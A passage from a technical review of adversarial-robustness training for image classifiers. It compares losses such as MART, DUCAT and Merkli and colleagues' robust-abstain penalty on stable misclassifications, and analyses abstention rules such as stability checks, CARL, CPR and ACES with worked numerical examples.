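| 0.5 to 0.7 | 322 | 346 |
| Above 0.7 | 4,958 | 5,072 |

MART protected 19 more images than CoW in the second group, which fits its emphasis on uncertain and misclassified images, but CoW protected 138 more among the easier images. Very few images in the two lowest groups withstood the attack under either method, so extra consistency there could add little robust accuracy.

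Comparing ARoW with CoW comes closest to testing the weight directly, since their losses otherwise have the same form. ARoW had 55.17% accuracy under its hardest AutoAttack component, 0.4 points more than CoW, and its natural accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Robust accuracy thus differed little whether the consistency term put most of its weight on errors or gave them little. The paper used different values of λ for the two methods, and it did not measure the effect on stable errors.

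### DUCAT: give perturbed copies another class

In Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training (DUCAT), Wang, Liu and colleagues question the assumption that a clean image and its perturbed copy should have the same label during training. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, using plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and another method with an added consistency term. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. All four failed on up to 40% of the perturbed images. The researchers concluded that requiring the same label is too strict a training target, whichever method is used.

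That 40% includes correct predictions that the attack overturned, as do the failures that Wang and Liu studied, so it does not measure stable errors. The overlap might also mean only that some images are hard for a ResNet-18.

DUCAT adds one dummy class for each original class, so a ten-class network has 20 outputs. A clean photograph of a truck has "truck" as its main target and "dummy truck" as its secondary one. The perturbed copy has the same two targets with the priorities reversed. If y + C is the dummy class for label y, the loss is

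α · [ −β₁ log p_y(x) − (1 − β₁) log p_(y+C)(x) ] + (1 − α) · [ −β₂ log p_(y+C)(x′) − (1 − β₂) log p_y(x′) ]

where α divides the weight between the clean image and its copy, and β₁ and β₂ set the share of each main target. When the network is in use, the program converts any dummy prediction back to the original class, so "dummy truck" becomes "truck". The secondary targets are essential. Without them, a trial network did very well against the attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

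On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to plain adversarial training raised natural accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. Adding it to MART raised natural accuracy from 77.93% to 80.65% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.70% to 50.18%. Adding it to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy by half a point but lowered natural accuracy by 1.9 points.

The robust accuracies are probably too high. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that standard attacks only try to make some class other than the true one score highest. The dummy class is the easiest to reach, so an attack on a truck may stop at "dummy truck" and count as a success, even though the program then converts that answer back to "truck". A fair attack has to look for an input that makes the final answer wrong.

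The same conversion matters for counting stable errors. If an attack changes the network's internal label for a photograph of a truck from "ship" to "dummy ship", the final answer is "ship" both times, so the error is still stable for the user.

### What the disagreement turns on

The methods rest on different assumptions about why an image is misclassified. MMA and A3T assume that the network can still learn the image if training does not make it harder. MART allows that the image may be too difficult to correct and is meant to smooth the output around it. ARoW strengthens consistency where the attack most lowers the probability of the true label, whether or not the clean prediction is right. DUCAT changes the target for every perturbed image.

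Their effect on stable errors also depends on which label a fragile error changes to. The next table shows this for the earlier example of 1,000 test images, in which 50 stable errors became fragile. It gives the average penalty before and after, with indicators in place of the smooth functions, all weights equal to 1 and MMA using the usual perturbation size. In the middle column, ARoW's condition also requires the true label to have a probability of at least 1/2 at the point where it appears.

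| Method | Fragile errors change only to the true label | Fragile errors change only to another wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| MART | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.53 |
| ARoW | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.53 |
| CoW | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| MMA | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| A3T | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.40 |

MART and ARoW never give a lower loss to the model with fewer stable errors, and they give it a higher loss when the errors change to another wrong label. CoW and MMA give both models the same loss. Only A3T can give that model a lower loss, and only because a neighbouring point now has the correct label. For a user who checks stability, a change from one wrong label to another, such as "ship" to "aeroplane", is as good a warning as a change to the correct one, but none of the five losses rewards it.

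## How can a loss penalise stable errors directly?

A direct penalty has to assign a higher loss to a wrong prediction that persists under every permitted perturbation than to one that does not. Merkli and colleagues trained networks with this aim, raising robust accuracy and lowering robust misclassification together. An earlier version of their paper, *Avoiding Robust Misclassifications for Improved Robustness without Accuracy Loss*, reported up to 97.28% fewer stable errors. A network can achieve such a reduction without correcting any answers, because an error also stops counting as stable when a permitted perturbation can change the prediction.

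### Two targets in one objective

With indicators, the joint aim for one image is to minimise

a · ( 1 − 1[f(x) = y] · S(x) ) + b · 1[f(x) ≠ y] · S(x)

The first part is robust error, weighted by a, and the second is robust misclassification, weighted by b. This expression only restates the aim. A trainable loss needs smooth functions in place of the indicators, as in the generic product penalty described earlier.

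| Prediction | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 0 |
| Correct and fragile | a |
| Wrong and fragile | a |
| Wrong and stable | a + b |

In the running example of 1,000 test images, 50 stable errors became fragile and nothing else changed. With a = b = 1, the average penalty falls from 0.47 to 0.42, whether the model now gives the perturbed copies the true label or another wrong one. None of the losses in the previous section falls in both cases.

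The ratio of b to a determines how many correct and stable predictions are worth losing to remove one stable error. Suppose a penalty removes 68 of the 70 stable errors but also makes 100 of the 600 correct and stable predictions fragile. With a = b = 1, this change raises the average penalty from 0.47 to 0.502, so training should discourage it. With a = 1 and b = 2, the average falls from 0.54 to 0.504, so training should encourage the change. The average penalty stays the same when b is about 1.47 times a.

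### An earlier loss that separated errors

The idea of giving misclassified images their own robustness term predates Merkli and colleagues' paper. *Deep Defense* (2018) adds a penalty based on r, the size of an image's adversarial perturbation relative to the size of the image. A large r means the prediction is hard to change. The first form of this objective appears to enlarge the perturbation for every training image, including those the network gets wrong.

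The revised form sums over misclassified and correctly classified images separately and gives each sum its own scaling factor. It also applies an exponential function to r, because with a linear function, extremely robust images dominated the term and images with a small r did not improve enough.

If the penalty on a correct prediction is e^(−cr) with c = 10, it falls at a rate of 6.1 per unit of r at r = 0.05, but only 0.5 at r = 0.3, so training concentrates on the correct predictions that are easiest to overturn. The penalty on an error can instead take the form e^(dr) with d > 0. This rises more steeply as r grows, so training works hardest to reduce r for the most stable errors.

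A distance-based penalty of this kind keeps falling as the distance shrinks, even after an error has become fragile at the ε that matters to the user. A penalty on the indicator S(x) is zero as soon as the label changes anywhere in the ball.

### Empirical, certified and abstaining versions

The paper's official code, which ymerkli published as *robust-abstain*, contains three losses. The documentation gives their names and purposes but not their formulas, which are in the code.

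| Loss | Description in the documentation |
|---|---|
| L_ERA | Empirical robustness abstain loss |
| L_CRA | Certified abstain loss |
| L_DGA | Loss inspired by Deep Gamblers |

Empirical robustness is measured with an attack, while certified robustness is proved by a certificate. Certificates miss some stable predictions, so training could reduce the number of certified errors while many of the errors that lose their certificates remain stable. This matters little to a user who rejects all uncertified predictions.

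The repository includes code for randomised smoothing, a common way to certify large networks. It classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and takes the most frequent label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and q is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58 and a share of 0.6 gives 0.06. To shorten the certified radius of a wrong answer, training has to make the noisy copies disagree.

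Deep Gamblers, the inspiration for the third loss, gives the network one more output, for declining to answer. If p_0 is the probability of that output, the original loss is equivalent, up to a constant, to

−log( p_y(x) + p_0(x) / o )

The number o, which is larger than 1, sets the loss for abstaining. With o = 2, a network that puts all its probability on abstaining has a loss of 0.69, the same as one that gives the true label a probability of 0.5 and never abstains. If the network's expected loss without abstaining is higher than 0.69, abstaining lowers it.

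If a network has an abstain output, it can learn to abstain throughout the perturbation ball, which removes a stable error without correcting it or making it fragile. The user then doesn't need to run an attack to find out that the answer is unreliable.

However, a model that learns to abstain can leave most samples unanswered. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (2020) trained models of program code to abstain because adversarial training had improved their robustness only slightly. A single model answered 17–20% of the samples, and training several models raised this to 30%. Those models then helped to train others that answered every sample. For one type of network, the GGNN, accuracy was 1.9% higher than with adversarial training and 1.0% higher than with standard training.

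### Fine-tuning a robust network

Merkli and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already robust. ymerkli's repository contains three CIFAR-10 networks fine-tuned with L_ERA at ε = 2/255: a ResNet-50 first trained with TRADES, and two WideResNet-28-10 networks, one from Carmon and colleagues and one from Gowal and colleagues. All three were originally trained at ε = 8/255. The repository also contains networks fine-tuned at ε = 1/255.

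The example command for the Carmon network has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training attack | PGD, L-infinity norm |
| Perturbation limit | 2/255 |
| Length | 50 epochs |
| Batch size | 200 images |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001, with a schedule named "trades" |
| Weights "beta" and "beta-gamma" | 1.0 each |
| Evaluation | Every five epochs |

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this comes to 250 updates per epoch and 12,500 in total.

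The change from 8/255 to 2/255 affects the penalty. If the smallest perturbation that changes a misclassified input's predicted label is 5/255, the error is fragile at 8/255 but stable at 2/255. For the same network, at least as many errors are therefore stable at 2/255 as at 8/255, and usually more. The same is true of correct predictions.

Fine-tuning at a smaller ε would change a network even without a new penalty. The network no longer has to keep its label constant over such a large ball, which may let it classify more images correctly. Comparing the original network with the L_ERA version would mix this effect with the effect of the penalty. The repository's plotting command for the Gowal network avoids this problem by including copies fine-tuned with TRADES at the same ε. Both the TRADES and the L_ERA versions come with and without AutoAugment, a set of automatic alterations to the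 training images, so the effect of augmentation can be separated from the effect of the loss.

The command also includes two other baselines, softmax response and ACE. Softmax response rejects predictions with low confidence. ACE, from *Certify or Predict* by Mueller et al., pairs a certified network with an ordinary one. The paper reports 90.1% natural accuracy and 27.5% certified robustness for ACE on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The comparison with ACE is less even because its networks have a different architecture (Conv3 in the command) and are trained at 2/255 even when the test uses 1/255.

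The experiments used other datasets besides CIFAR-10. The repository supports CIFAR-100, Mapillary traffic signs, photographs of rail defects and synthetic data. The rail photographs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the work.

### What a 97.28% cut could mean

The 97.28% figure is the largest reduction across the experiments, so the typical reduction may have been smaller. It is also relative, so it would remove 6.8 percentage points if 7% of predictions started as stable errors, but less than one point if only 1% did. The abstract of the later workshop paper instead reports a robust accuracy of 87.8%, but that result comes from a combination of networks, so it does not measure the loss's effect on a single network.

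The comparison so far leaves out any drop in robust accuracy. The next table applies the maximum cut to the 1,000-image example, with three hypothetical drops.

| Outcome | Correct and stable | Wrong and stable | Share of stable predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 600 | 70 | 89.6% |
| No cost | 600 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Moderate cost | 500 | 2 | 99.6% |
| High cost | 300 | 2 | 99.3% |

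The last column barely changes when 300 good answers are lost. A paper could truthfully report a huge cut in stable errors and near-perfect reliability for a network that could no longer handle half the images it used to. Merkli and colleagues' plots of robust misclassification against robust accuracy are therefore more informative than the percentage. On such a plot, one network is clearly better than another if it has at least as many correct and stable predictions and fewer stable errors. If it has fewer of both, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

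A penalty should also be compared with methods that need no new training, such as requiring stability over a larger ball or using softmax response. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a larger certified radius more than halved the stable errors but lowered certified accuracy by 7 points. If either method removed as many stable errors as the penalty for the same loss of correct answers, there would be little point in fine-tuning with a special loss.

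### Fragile but still wrong

The serious objection to this kind of penalty is that it may leave the mistakes in place. Simple accounting can test this, because wrong predictions are either stable or fragile:

fragile errors = 1 − natural accuracy − robust misclassification

Suppose natural accuracy rises from 85% to 86% while robust misclassification falls from 7% to 0.2%. Stable errors fall by 6.8 points, but total errors fall by only one point, because the other 5.8 points become fragile errors, which rise from 8% to 13.8%.

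These totals can mask both corrections and new errors. In the running example, 50 stable errors became fragile. Every total would be the same if the network had instead corrected those 50 errors and made 50 new, fragile mistakes on images it used to classify correctly and stably.

ymerkli provides evaluation logs that record each test image's predicted class and whether the prediction was accurate and robust. Comparing the logs of a TRADES network with those of its L_ERA counterpart, image by image, would settle the matter by showing how many stable errors became correct, how many became fragile, and how many correct predictions changed.

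There is a geometric reason to expect some errors to become fragile without being corrected. If a photograph of a truck lies ten steps of 1/255 inside the "ship" region, and training moves the boundary straight towards it and then past it, the error becomes fragile before the boundary reaches the photograph.

| Perturbation limit | Boundary movement to make the error fragile | To correct it | To make it correct and stable |
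|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps |
| 8/255 | 2 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps |

At a limit of 8/255, making the error fragile takes a fifth of the boundary movement needed to correct it. At 2/255 it takes four-fifths, so an update large enough to make the error fragile nearly corrects it. This favours the small limits in Merkli and colleagues' experiments. But a flexible network can create a small pocket of another class near the photograph without moving the whole boundary, and still label the photograph "ship".

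Making an error fragile instead of stable helps only users who reject fragile predictions. Merkli and colleagues describe their networks as trained to be "robust only if they are accurate" and use stability to decide when to abstain.

Fragility gives weaker protection when someone has tampered with the image. Suppose ε is two steps, the truck photograph is at position 0, and the network answers "ship" everywhere to the right of −1. The error is fragile because the label changes one step to the left. An attacker can move the image two steps to the right. A user who then checks all points within two steps, from 0 to 4, finds only "ship" and accepts the wrong answer. If the user doubles the radius and checks from −2 to 6, they find the change.

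In general, a ball of radius 2ε around the altered image contains the whole ball of radius ε around the original. A thorough check at 2ε after the attack will therefore expose any error that was fragile at ε before it. ymerkli also doubles the perturbation region in experiments that use stability to select answers, and treats plots without the doubling as relevant only to the network in isolation. Thus, a low count of stable errors at ε does not show that a stability check at the same ε would withstand tampering.

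### Stronger attacks, other limits and new images

Weak attacks are less of a problem for a low count of stable errors than for a high robust accuracy, because missing a label change can only raise the count. If an evaluation finds two stable errors in 1,000 predictions, the true number is at most two.

The percentage cut is less certain, because a stronger attack may also reduce the starting count. Suppose 70 errors appear stable under a weak attack before training and two do afterwards, a cut of 97.1%. If a stronger attack breaks 30 of the original 70 but neither of the final two, the cut is from 40 to two, or 95%. If it instead breaks one of the final two and none of the original 70, the cut is from 70 to one, or 98.6%.

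A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, so the loss could appear to leave robust accuracy intact only because the test was weak. The released instructions train with PGD and evaluate with APGD, the self-tuning version included in AutoAttack. APGD is a better test than repeating the training attack, but it is still a gradient search. Running all four parts of AutoAttack on both correct and incorrect predictions would give a tighter estimate of the trade-off between robust accuracy and stable errors.

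A thorough search also matters after training, because an error might be fragile only at a few isolated points. An evaluation that finds one of these points would correctly classify the error as fragile, but a user with a faster, weaker attack could miss them all and accept the wrong answer.

Every point within 2/255 of an image is also within 4/255 and 8/255, so an error that is fragile at ε = 2/255 cannot become stable at these larger limits. Robust accuracy, however, can only fall as ε grows, and a network fine-tuned at 2/255 may lose much of the robustness at 8/255 that its original training gave it. At smaller limits, fragile errors can become stable. If the nearest change of label is 1.5/255 away, for example, the error is fragile at 2/255 but stable at 1/255.

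The repository's evaluation command tests the same network at limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. A useful comparison would show both accuracy measures at each limit, because a fall in stable errors at 16/255 means little if almost no prediction is stable there.

Making errors unstable is harder on new images, because the penalty applies only to errors on training images. If the network misclassifies 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, at most 500 images provide examples of stable errors. The network has to become fragile around the test images it will misclassify, without labels to identify them.

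The example commands evaluate on the test set, so the plots are based on images outside the training data. The training command also includes the test set. If the researchers used it to choose among settings or saved versions of a network, the best results would somewhat overstate performance. They trained many networks with different settings, so chance is more likely to have inflated a maximum such as 97.28%.

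No one appears to have independently replicated the results. Wang and Liu later found unusually consistent outputs on images that adversarially trained networks fail to classify, but did not test a penalty on stable errors. Full training takes considerable time and computing power, but the three released networks allow a smaller check on CIFAR-10. A notebook in the repository also compares standard training, TRADES and L_ERA on synthetic data.

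## How can stability decide when a model should abstain?

A program can use stability to decide whether to answer. It searches around each input for a point that the network labels differently, answers if it finds none, and abstains otherwise. Stable errors also pass this test, so the rule works well only if the network makes few of them. Merkli and colleagues also used the test to choose between two networks, sending inputs that fail it to the more accurate one.

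### What the rule lets through

Let x′ be the input that the program receives, which an attacker may have altered, and let r be the radius of the check. The program answers f(x′) if the network predicts that label everywhere in B_r(x′), and abstains otherwise.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) tested this rule on CIFAR-10 in *Playing it Safe*, which gives one of the few published counts of stable errors. They trained a WideResNet-28-5 with plain adversarial training at ε = 8/255 and used a gradient attack as the check. The table shows the results on unperturbed test images.

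| Check radius | Answered correctly | Abstained | Answered wrongly | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 77.1% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 90.0% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 95.0% |

The remaining wrong answers are the network's stable errors, plus any fragile ones for which the search failed to find a label change. Just under a third of this network's errors were stable at 4/255 and about a ninth at 8/255. Checking at 8/255 removes most mistakes but also rejects more than a third of the correct answers. A narrower check keeps more correct answers but also leaves more stable errors, so a penalty on stable errors can help most there.

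### What an attacker can still do

An attacker can move the original input x by up to ε, and the program sees only the result. Suppose the prediction is stable within 2ε of x and the program checks a radius of ε. For any altered input x′ within the attacker's reach and any point z that the check covers, the triangle inequality gives

|z − x| ≤ |z − x′| + |x′ − x| ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

Every such z has the same label as x, so the altered input passes the check and the program gives the same answer as for x. The attacker therefore cannot change the answer or force the program to abstain.

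Even if the label is stable within ε of x, the program may abstain after an attacker perturbs x. Suppose ε is two steps and the nearest change of label is three steps to the right of x. The untouched input passes, but if the attacker moves it two steps to the right, the change is only one step away and the program abstains.

Even then, a check of radius ε stops an attacker from replacing a correct prediction with a wrong one. The ball around x′ includes x, so if x′ passes, the model gives it the same label as x. The check doesn't protect against fragile errors in the same way, because an attacker can move a misclassified input until it passes, as in the earlier truck example. In Laidlaw and Feizi's test with a check of radius 8/255, the share of images that received wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 11.7% when an attacker could perturb them by up to 8/255.

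Laidlaw and Feizi proved a general version of this trade-off. Give each image a signed margin, which is its distance from the decision boundary if the prediction is correct and minus that distance if it is wrong. Let F(t) be the share of images with a signed margin below t. Boundary ties aside,

share of unperturbed images not answered correctly = F(r)

share of images an attacker can turn into wrong answers ≤ F(ε − r)

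A larger r raises the first figure and lowers the second. At r = ε, the limit on wrong answers is F(0), the network's natural error, which was 22.9% in their test. At r = 2ε, the limit is F(−ε), the rate of robust misclassification at ε. A check at 2ε therefore still accepts every error that is stable at 3ε, and possibly any error that is stable at ε. Reducing stable errors in training directly lowers this limit.

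### Detection at one radius, classification at half of it

A classifier that abstains on altered inputs is a kind of detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector robust on an image if it answers the unperturbed image correctly and, for every perturbation within ε, either answers correctly or abstains. Tramèr proved that, with unlimited computing time, building such a detector is equivalent to building an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2.

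The stability rule uses the classifier itself as the detector. The program abstains unless the classifier gives the same label throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around the input. Suppose the classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x, and the input x′ is within ε of x. If a wrong answer at x′ passed the check, the classifier would give that wrong label throughout the ball of radius ε/2 around x′. But the midpoint between x and x′ lies in both balls and cannot have two labels, so no wrong answer can pass.

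In the other direction, the classifier first runs the detector on the altered input. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives it. The original image is one such input. Any other accepted input it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The search is impractical with a neural network, but it needs no extra training data.

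Tramèr's radius is smaller than the doubled one because its guarantee is weaker. Let s be the distance from x within which the prediction is correct and stable. The table gives the smallest s that is enough for each guarantee against an attack of 8/255.

| Check radius | Unperturbed image answered, and no attack causes a wrong answer | No attack causes a wrong answer or an abstention |
|---|---|---|
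| 2/255 | 6/255 | 10/255 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 12/255 |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |

In the middle column, s must be at least r so that the unperturbed image passes, and at least ε − r so that the two balls meet. The smallest value that satisfies both conditions is ε/2. The last column is ε + r.

The detector built this way classifies an unperturbed image correctly only if the classifier is correct and stable on that image, so the detector's natural accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. In the running example of 1,000 images, this accuracy is 60% both before and after the penalty. Tramèr's measure counts abstaining on an unperturbed image as an error, so turning 50 wrong answers into abstentions does not change it.

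The equivalence can also test whether a claim about detection is plausible. One detector's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found that the results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best available, mostly because researchers had not tested the detectors against attackers who knew about them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 survey of ten detection methods, had already reported this weakness and found that many of the methods failed even against attackers who were unaware of them.

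Certified results fit the theory much better. A certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Sending fragile inputs to a second network

When a model abstains on fragile inputs, another model or a person has to handle them. A combined model uses a robust network only for inputs that pass the stability check and sends the rest to a standard network, which is more accurate on unperturbed images but easy to attack.

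The running example shows how much this design depends on stable errors. We assume that its counts are for the radius used in the check, and that the standard network correctly classifies 95% of the images it receives.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network correct | 600 | 600 |
| Robust network wrong | 70 | 20 |
| Images sent to the standard network | 330 | 380 |
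| Standard network correct | 313.5 | 361 |
| Natural accuracy of the combined model | about 91.4% | 96.1% |

If the standard network were also 95% accurate on all 1,000 images, it would, on its own, beat the combined model without the penalty but lose to it once the penalty is applied. With 600 correct and stable predictions, the combined model beats the standard network only if it makes at most 31 stable errors.

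The 95% is probably too high, because fragile images tend to be harder and the robust network misclassifies the 50 that the penalty adds. If the standard network classified only half of those 50 correctly, natural accuracy would rise to 93.9% instead of 96.1%. But making an error fragile is now useful even if the robust network never learns the right answer, because another network may classify the image correctly.

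Forced abstentions are more dangerous in a combined model than in one that declines to predict. An attacker who makes a correct prediction fail the check sends the image to the standard network, where the same perturbation may cause an error. An image counts as robust at ε without relying on the standard network only if the robust network is correct and stable within 2ε. ymerkli's instructions follow this rule, testing the combined model at 1/255 and the selector at 2/255.

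Merkli and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 they raised robust accuracy from 26.2% to 87.8% and natural accuracy from 97.8% to 98.0%. The starting figures almost certainly describe the standard network alone, a WideResNet-40-10, since robust CIFAR-10 networks have much lower natural accuracy, while the final figures describe the combined model. The 61.6-point gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from adding a robust network and a selector to a network with almost no defence, and any good robust network might have produced most of it. Comparing L_ERA, the abstain loss, with TRADES fine-tuning inside the same combination would isolate the effect of L_ERA.

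The natural accuracy is more informative about stable errors. The combined model is wrong on 2.0% of unperturbed images, and these include every stable error that passes the selector, so the robust network has stable errors on at most 2.0% of images at the radius used for selection. Laidlaw and Feizi's network, which was older and less accurate, had stable errors on 7.0% of images at 4/255 and must have had at least as many at any smaller radius.

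The robust accuracy is plausible too. Tramèr lists 85% at 2/255 for a leading network trained without outside data, while Merkli and colleagues fine-tuned for small perturbations and started some of their networks from models trained with extra images. But a perturbation of 1/255 is tiny, and the result does not show how well the combination would perform at the usual 8/255.

### ACE and ACES: a separate selector

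ACE, the combined model by Mueller et al. that Merkli and colleagues used as a baseline, does not select by stability. As Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Robust and Accurate*, its output is

s(x) · f_certified(x) + (1 − s(x)) · f_core(x)

where s(x) is 1 if the selector chooses the certified network and 0 if it chooses the accurate "core" network. The selector is either a separate network trained for the job or a limit on the entropy of the certified network's output, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. A certificate for the whole model has to prove that neither the selector's choice nor the certified network's label changes within ε. It needs no doubled radius because it covers the selector directly.

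The certificates in ACE suit only small networks. ACES, the version by Horváth and colleagues, can handle ImageNet because it uses randomised smoothing for both the selector and the robust network. If the selector's votes on noisy copies of the input clearly favour the robust network, ACES returns that network's answer with the smaller of the selector's and the robust network's certified radii. If they clearly favour the core network, it returns that network's answer without a guarantee. If they clearly favour neither, it abstains unless both networks agree.

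A trained selector worked much better than the entropy limit in ACE, but the entropy limit worked better in ACES. The entropy limit also lets engineers change the balance between accuracy and robustness after training. The table shows ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 as the robust network and a larger EfficientNet-B7 as the core network.

| Entropy limit | Natural accuracy | Certifiably sent to the robust network | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 1.0 |
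|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 100% | 42.2% |

A strict limit excludes most stable errors without any special training loss. At a limit of 0.1, the selector's choice is certified at radius 1.0 for 31.8% of images. Since 28.2% are also certified as correct, certified errors at that radius make up at most 3.6% of images. At a limit of 0.3, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 23.6%. However, the robust network classifies fewer images under the strict limit, and certified accuracy is 14 points lower than when it classifies them all.

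Chaining several robust networks is riskier. A cascade tries each network in turn and uses the first whose certificate holds. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every individual certificate is valid. Suppose network A has no certificate at x, so the cascade returns network B's certified prediction, "truck". At a nearby x′, network A may have a certificate for "ship", and the cascade then returns "ship". Increasing B's radius does not help, because the change comes from A.

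Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the worst case, a cascade's answers were supposedly certified and correct on 97% of the test set, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. The cascades were almost always less robust than their best single network. Weighted voting among the networks avoids the false certificates.

In theory, a cascade can still be safe if each network is robust to a larger set of perturbations than the attacker can use. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) combines networks that are each robust on only a small share of inputs, and proves that this requires robustness to a larger set. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) analyses such a cascade with perturbation sets of any shape. If the attacker's set is a ball of radius ε, the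 larger set is the ball of radius 2ε, the same doubling as before.

### CARL: learning when to abstain

A network can also learn to abstain instead of having a program search around every input. Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), by Laidlaw and Feizi, adds an abstain class a to the network's outputs. The loss for one image is

−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x̃) + η · ‖G(x)‖₁

The first term rewards the correct answer on the unperturbed image. The second applies to a perturbed copy x̃ and is small if the network either classifies it correctly or abstains. The third keeps the gap between the true label's score and its strongest rival from changing too quickly with the input (G is the gradient of that gap). Laidlaw and Feizi tried two versions of ℓ:

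ℓ₁ = −log( p_y(x̃) + p_a(x̃) )

ℓ₂ = ( −log p_y(x̃) ) · ( −log p_a(x̃) )

If the network gives the perturbed copy of a truck image probabilities of 0.1 for "truck", 0.8 for "abstain" and 0.1 for "ship", ordinary cross-entropy is 2.30, while ℓ₁ is 0.11 and ℓ₂ is 0.51. A larger λ makes the network more likely to abstain.

The attack used in training has to produce a wrong class without triggering an abstention. It therefore maximises the lead of the strongest wrong class over both "truck" and "abstain":

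max over i ≠ y, a of z_i(x̃) − max( z_y(x̃), z_a(x̃) )

Attacking ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ directly often failed because their gradients were unhelpful. The researchers also had to switch at random between two attacks during training, because a network trained against only one tended to be weak against the other.

The next table compares CARL, using ℓ₂, with the stability check on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of images for which an attack within 8/255 produced a wrong answer.

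| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability check, 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Stability check, 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

On unperturbed images, CARL gives more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones than the stability check. With λ = 1/2, at most 1.3% of images are errors, so at most 1.3% can be stable errors. Under attack the two methods are close, but CARL had the harder test because its figures count an image if any of six attacks succeeded, while the stability check was tested against only a 100-step PGD attack. Both methods abstained on nearly all images of pure noise at these settings.

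### CPR: when abstaining has a cost

Laidlaw and Feizi, like Tramèr, let a model abstain on any perturbed image without penalty. A model can then score well by rejecting images whose changes are too small to matter. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign could need a human to take over.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, set a cost that depends on d, the size of the perturbation. Their step cost is 1 when d is at most α₀ε and 0 beyond that. Their ramp cost is

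(1 − d/ε)^t

With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting an image perturbed by 2/255 gives a loss of 0.56, and rejecting one perturbed by 6/255 gives a loss of 0.06. A wrong answer always gives a loss of 1. The total robust loss is the highest loss an attacker can cause for each image, averaged over all images.

Chen and colleagues' method, Consistent Prediction-based Rejection (CPR), applies the stability rule with a small radius. It trains the network with plain adversarial training or TRADES and uses the rejection penalties only for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, they chose a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4/255, so that the check rejected about 5% of correctly classified validation images. For attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, the check blocks every wrong answer if the network gives the correct label everywhere within 6.6/255 of the image and the check's search misses nothing.

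The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 with the ramp cost at t = 2. The baseline rejects answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, again set to reject about 5% of correct answers.

| Training | Attack limit | Reject by confidence | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.507 | 0.443 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
| Plain adversarial training | 16/255 | 0.895 | 0.836 |
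| TRADES | 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

CPR does better throughout, though an attack at 16/255 still defeats it on most images. On MNIST, with attacks of the size used in training, CPR scored 0.133 under this ramp cost, worse than the 0.097 for plain adversarial training with rejection by confidence. Small perturbations are easy to classify correctly on MNIST, but CPR tends to reject large ones, and this ramp cost penalises those rejections more than the other costs tested do.

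Penalising rejections of slightly perturbed images also exposed a weakness in CCAT, a method that trains networks to be unsure about perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, its loss was 0.723 when rejections were penalised only for unperturbed images, but 1.000 when the penalty extended to perturbations of up to 0.4/255. In the second case, the attacks caused every test image to be misclassified or rejected. For 27.7% of the images, the only failure was a rejection after an almost invisible change.

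### Running an attack on every input

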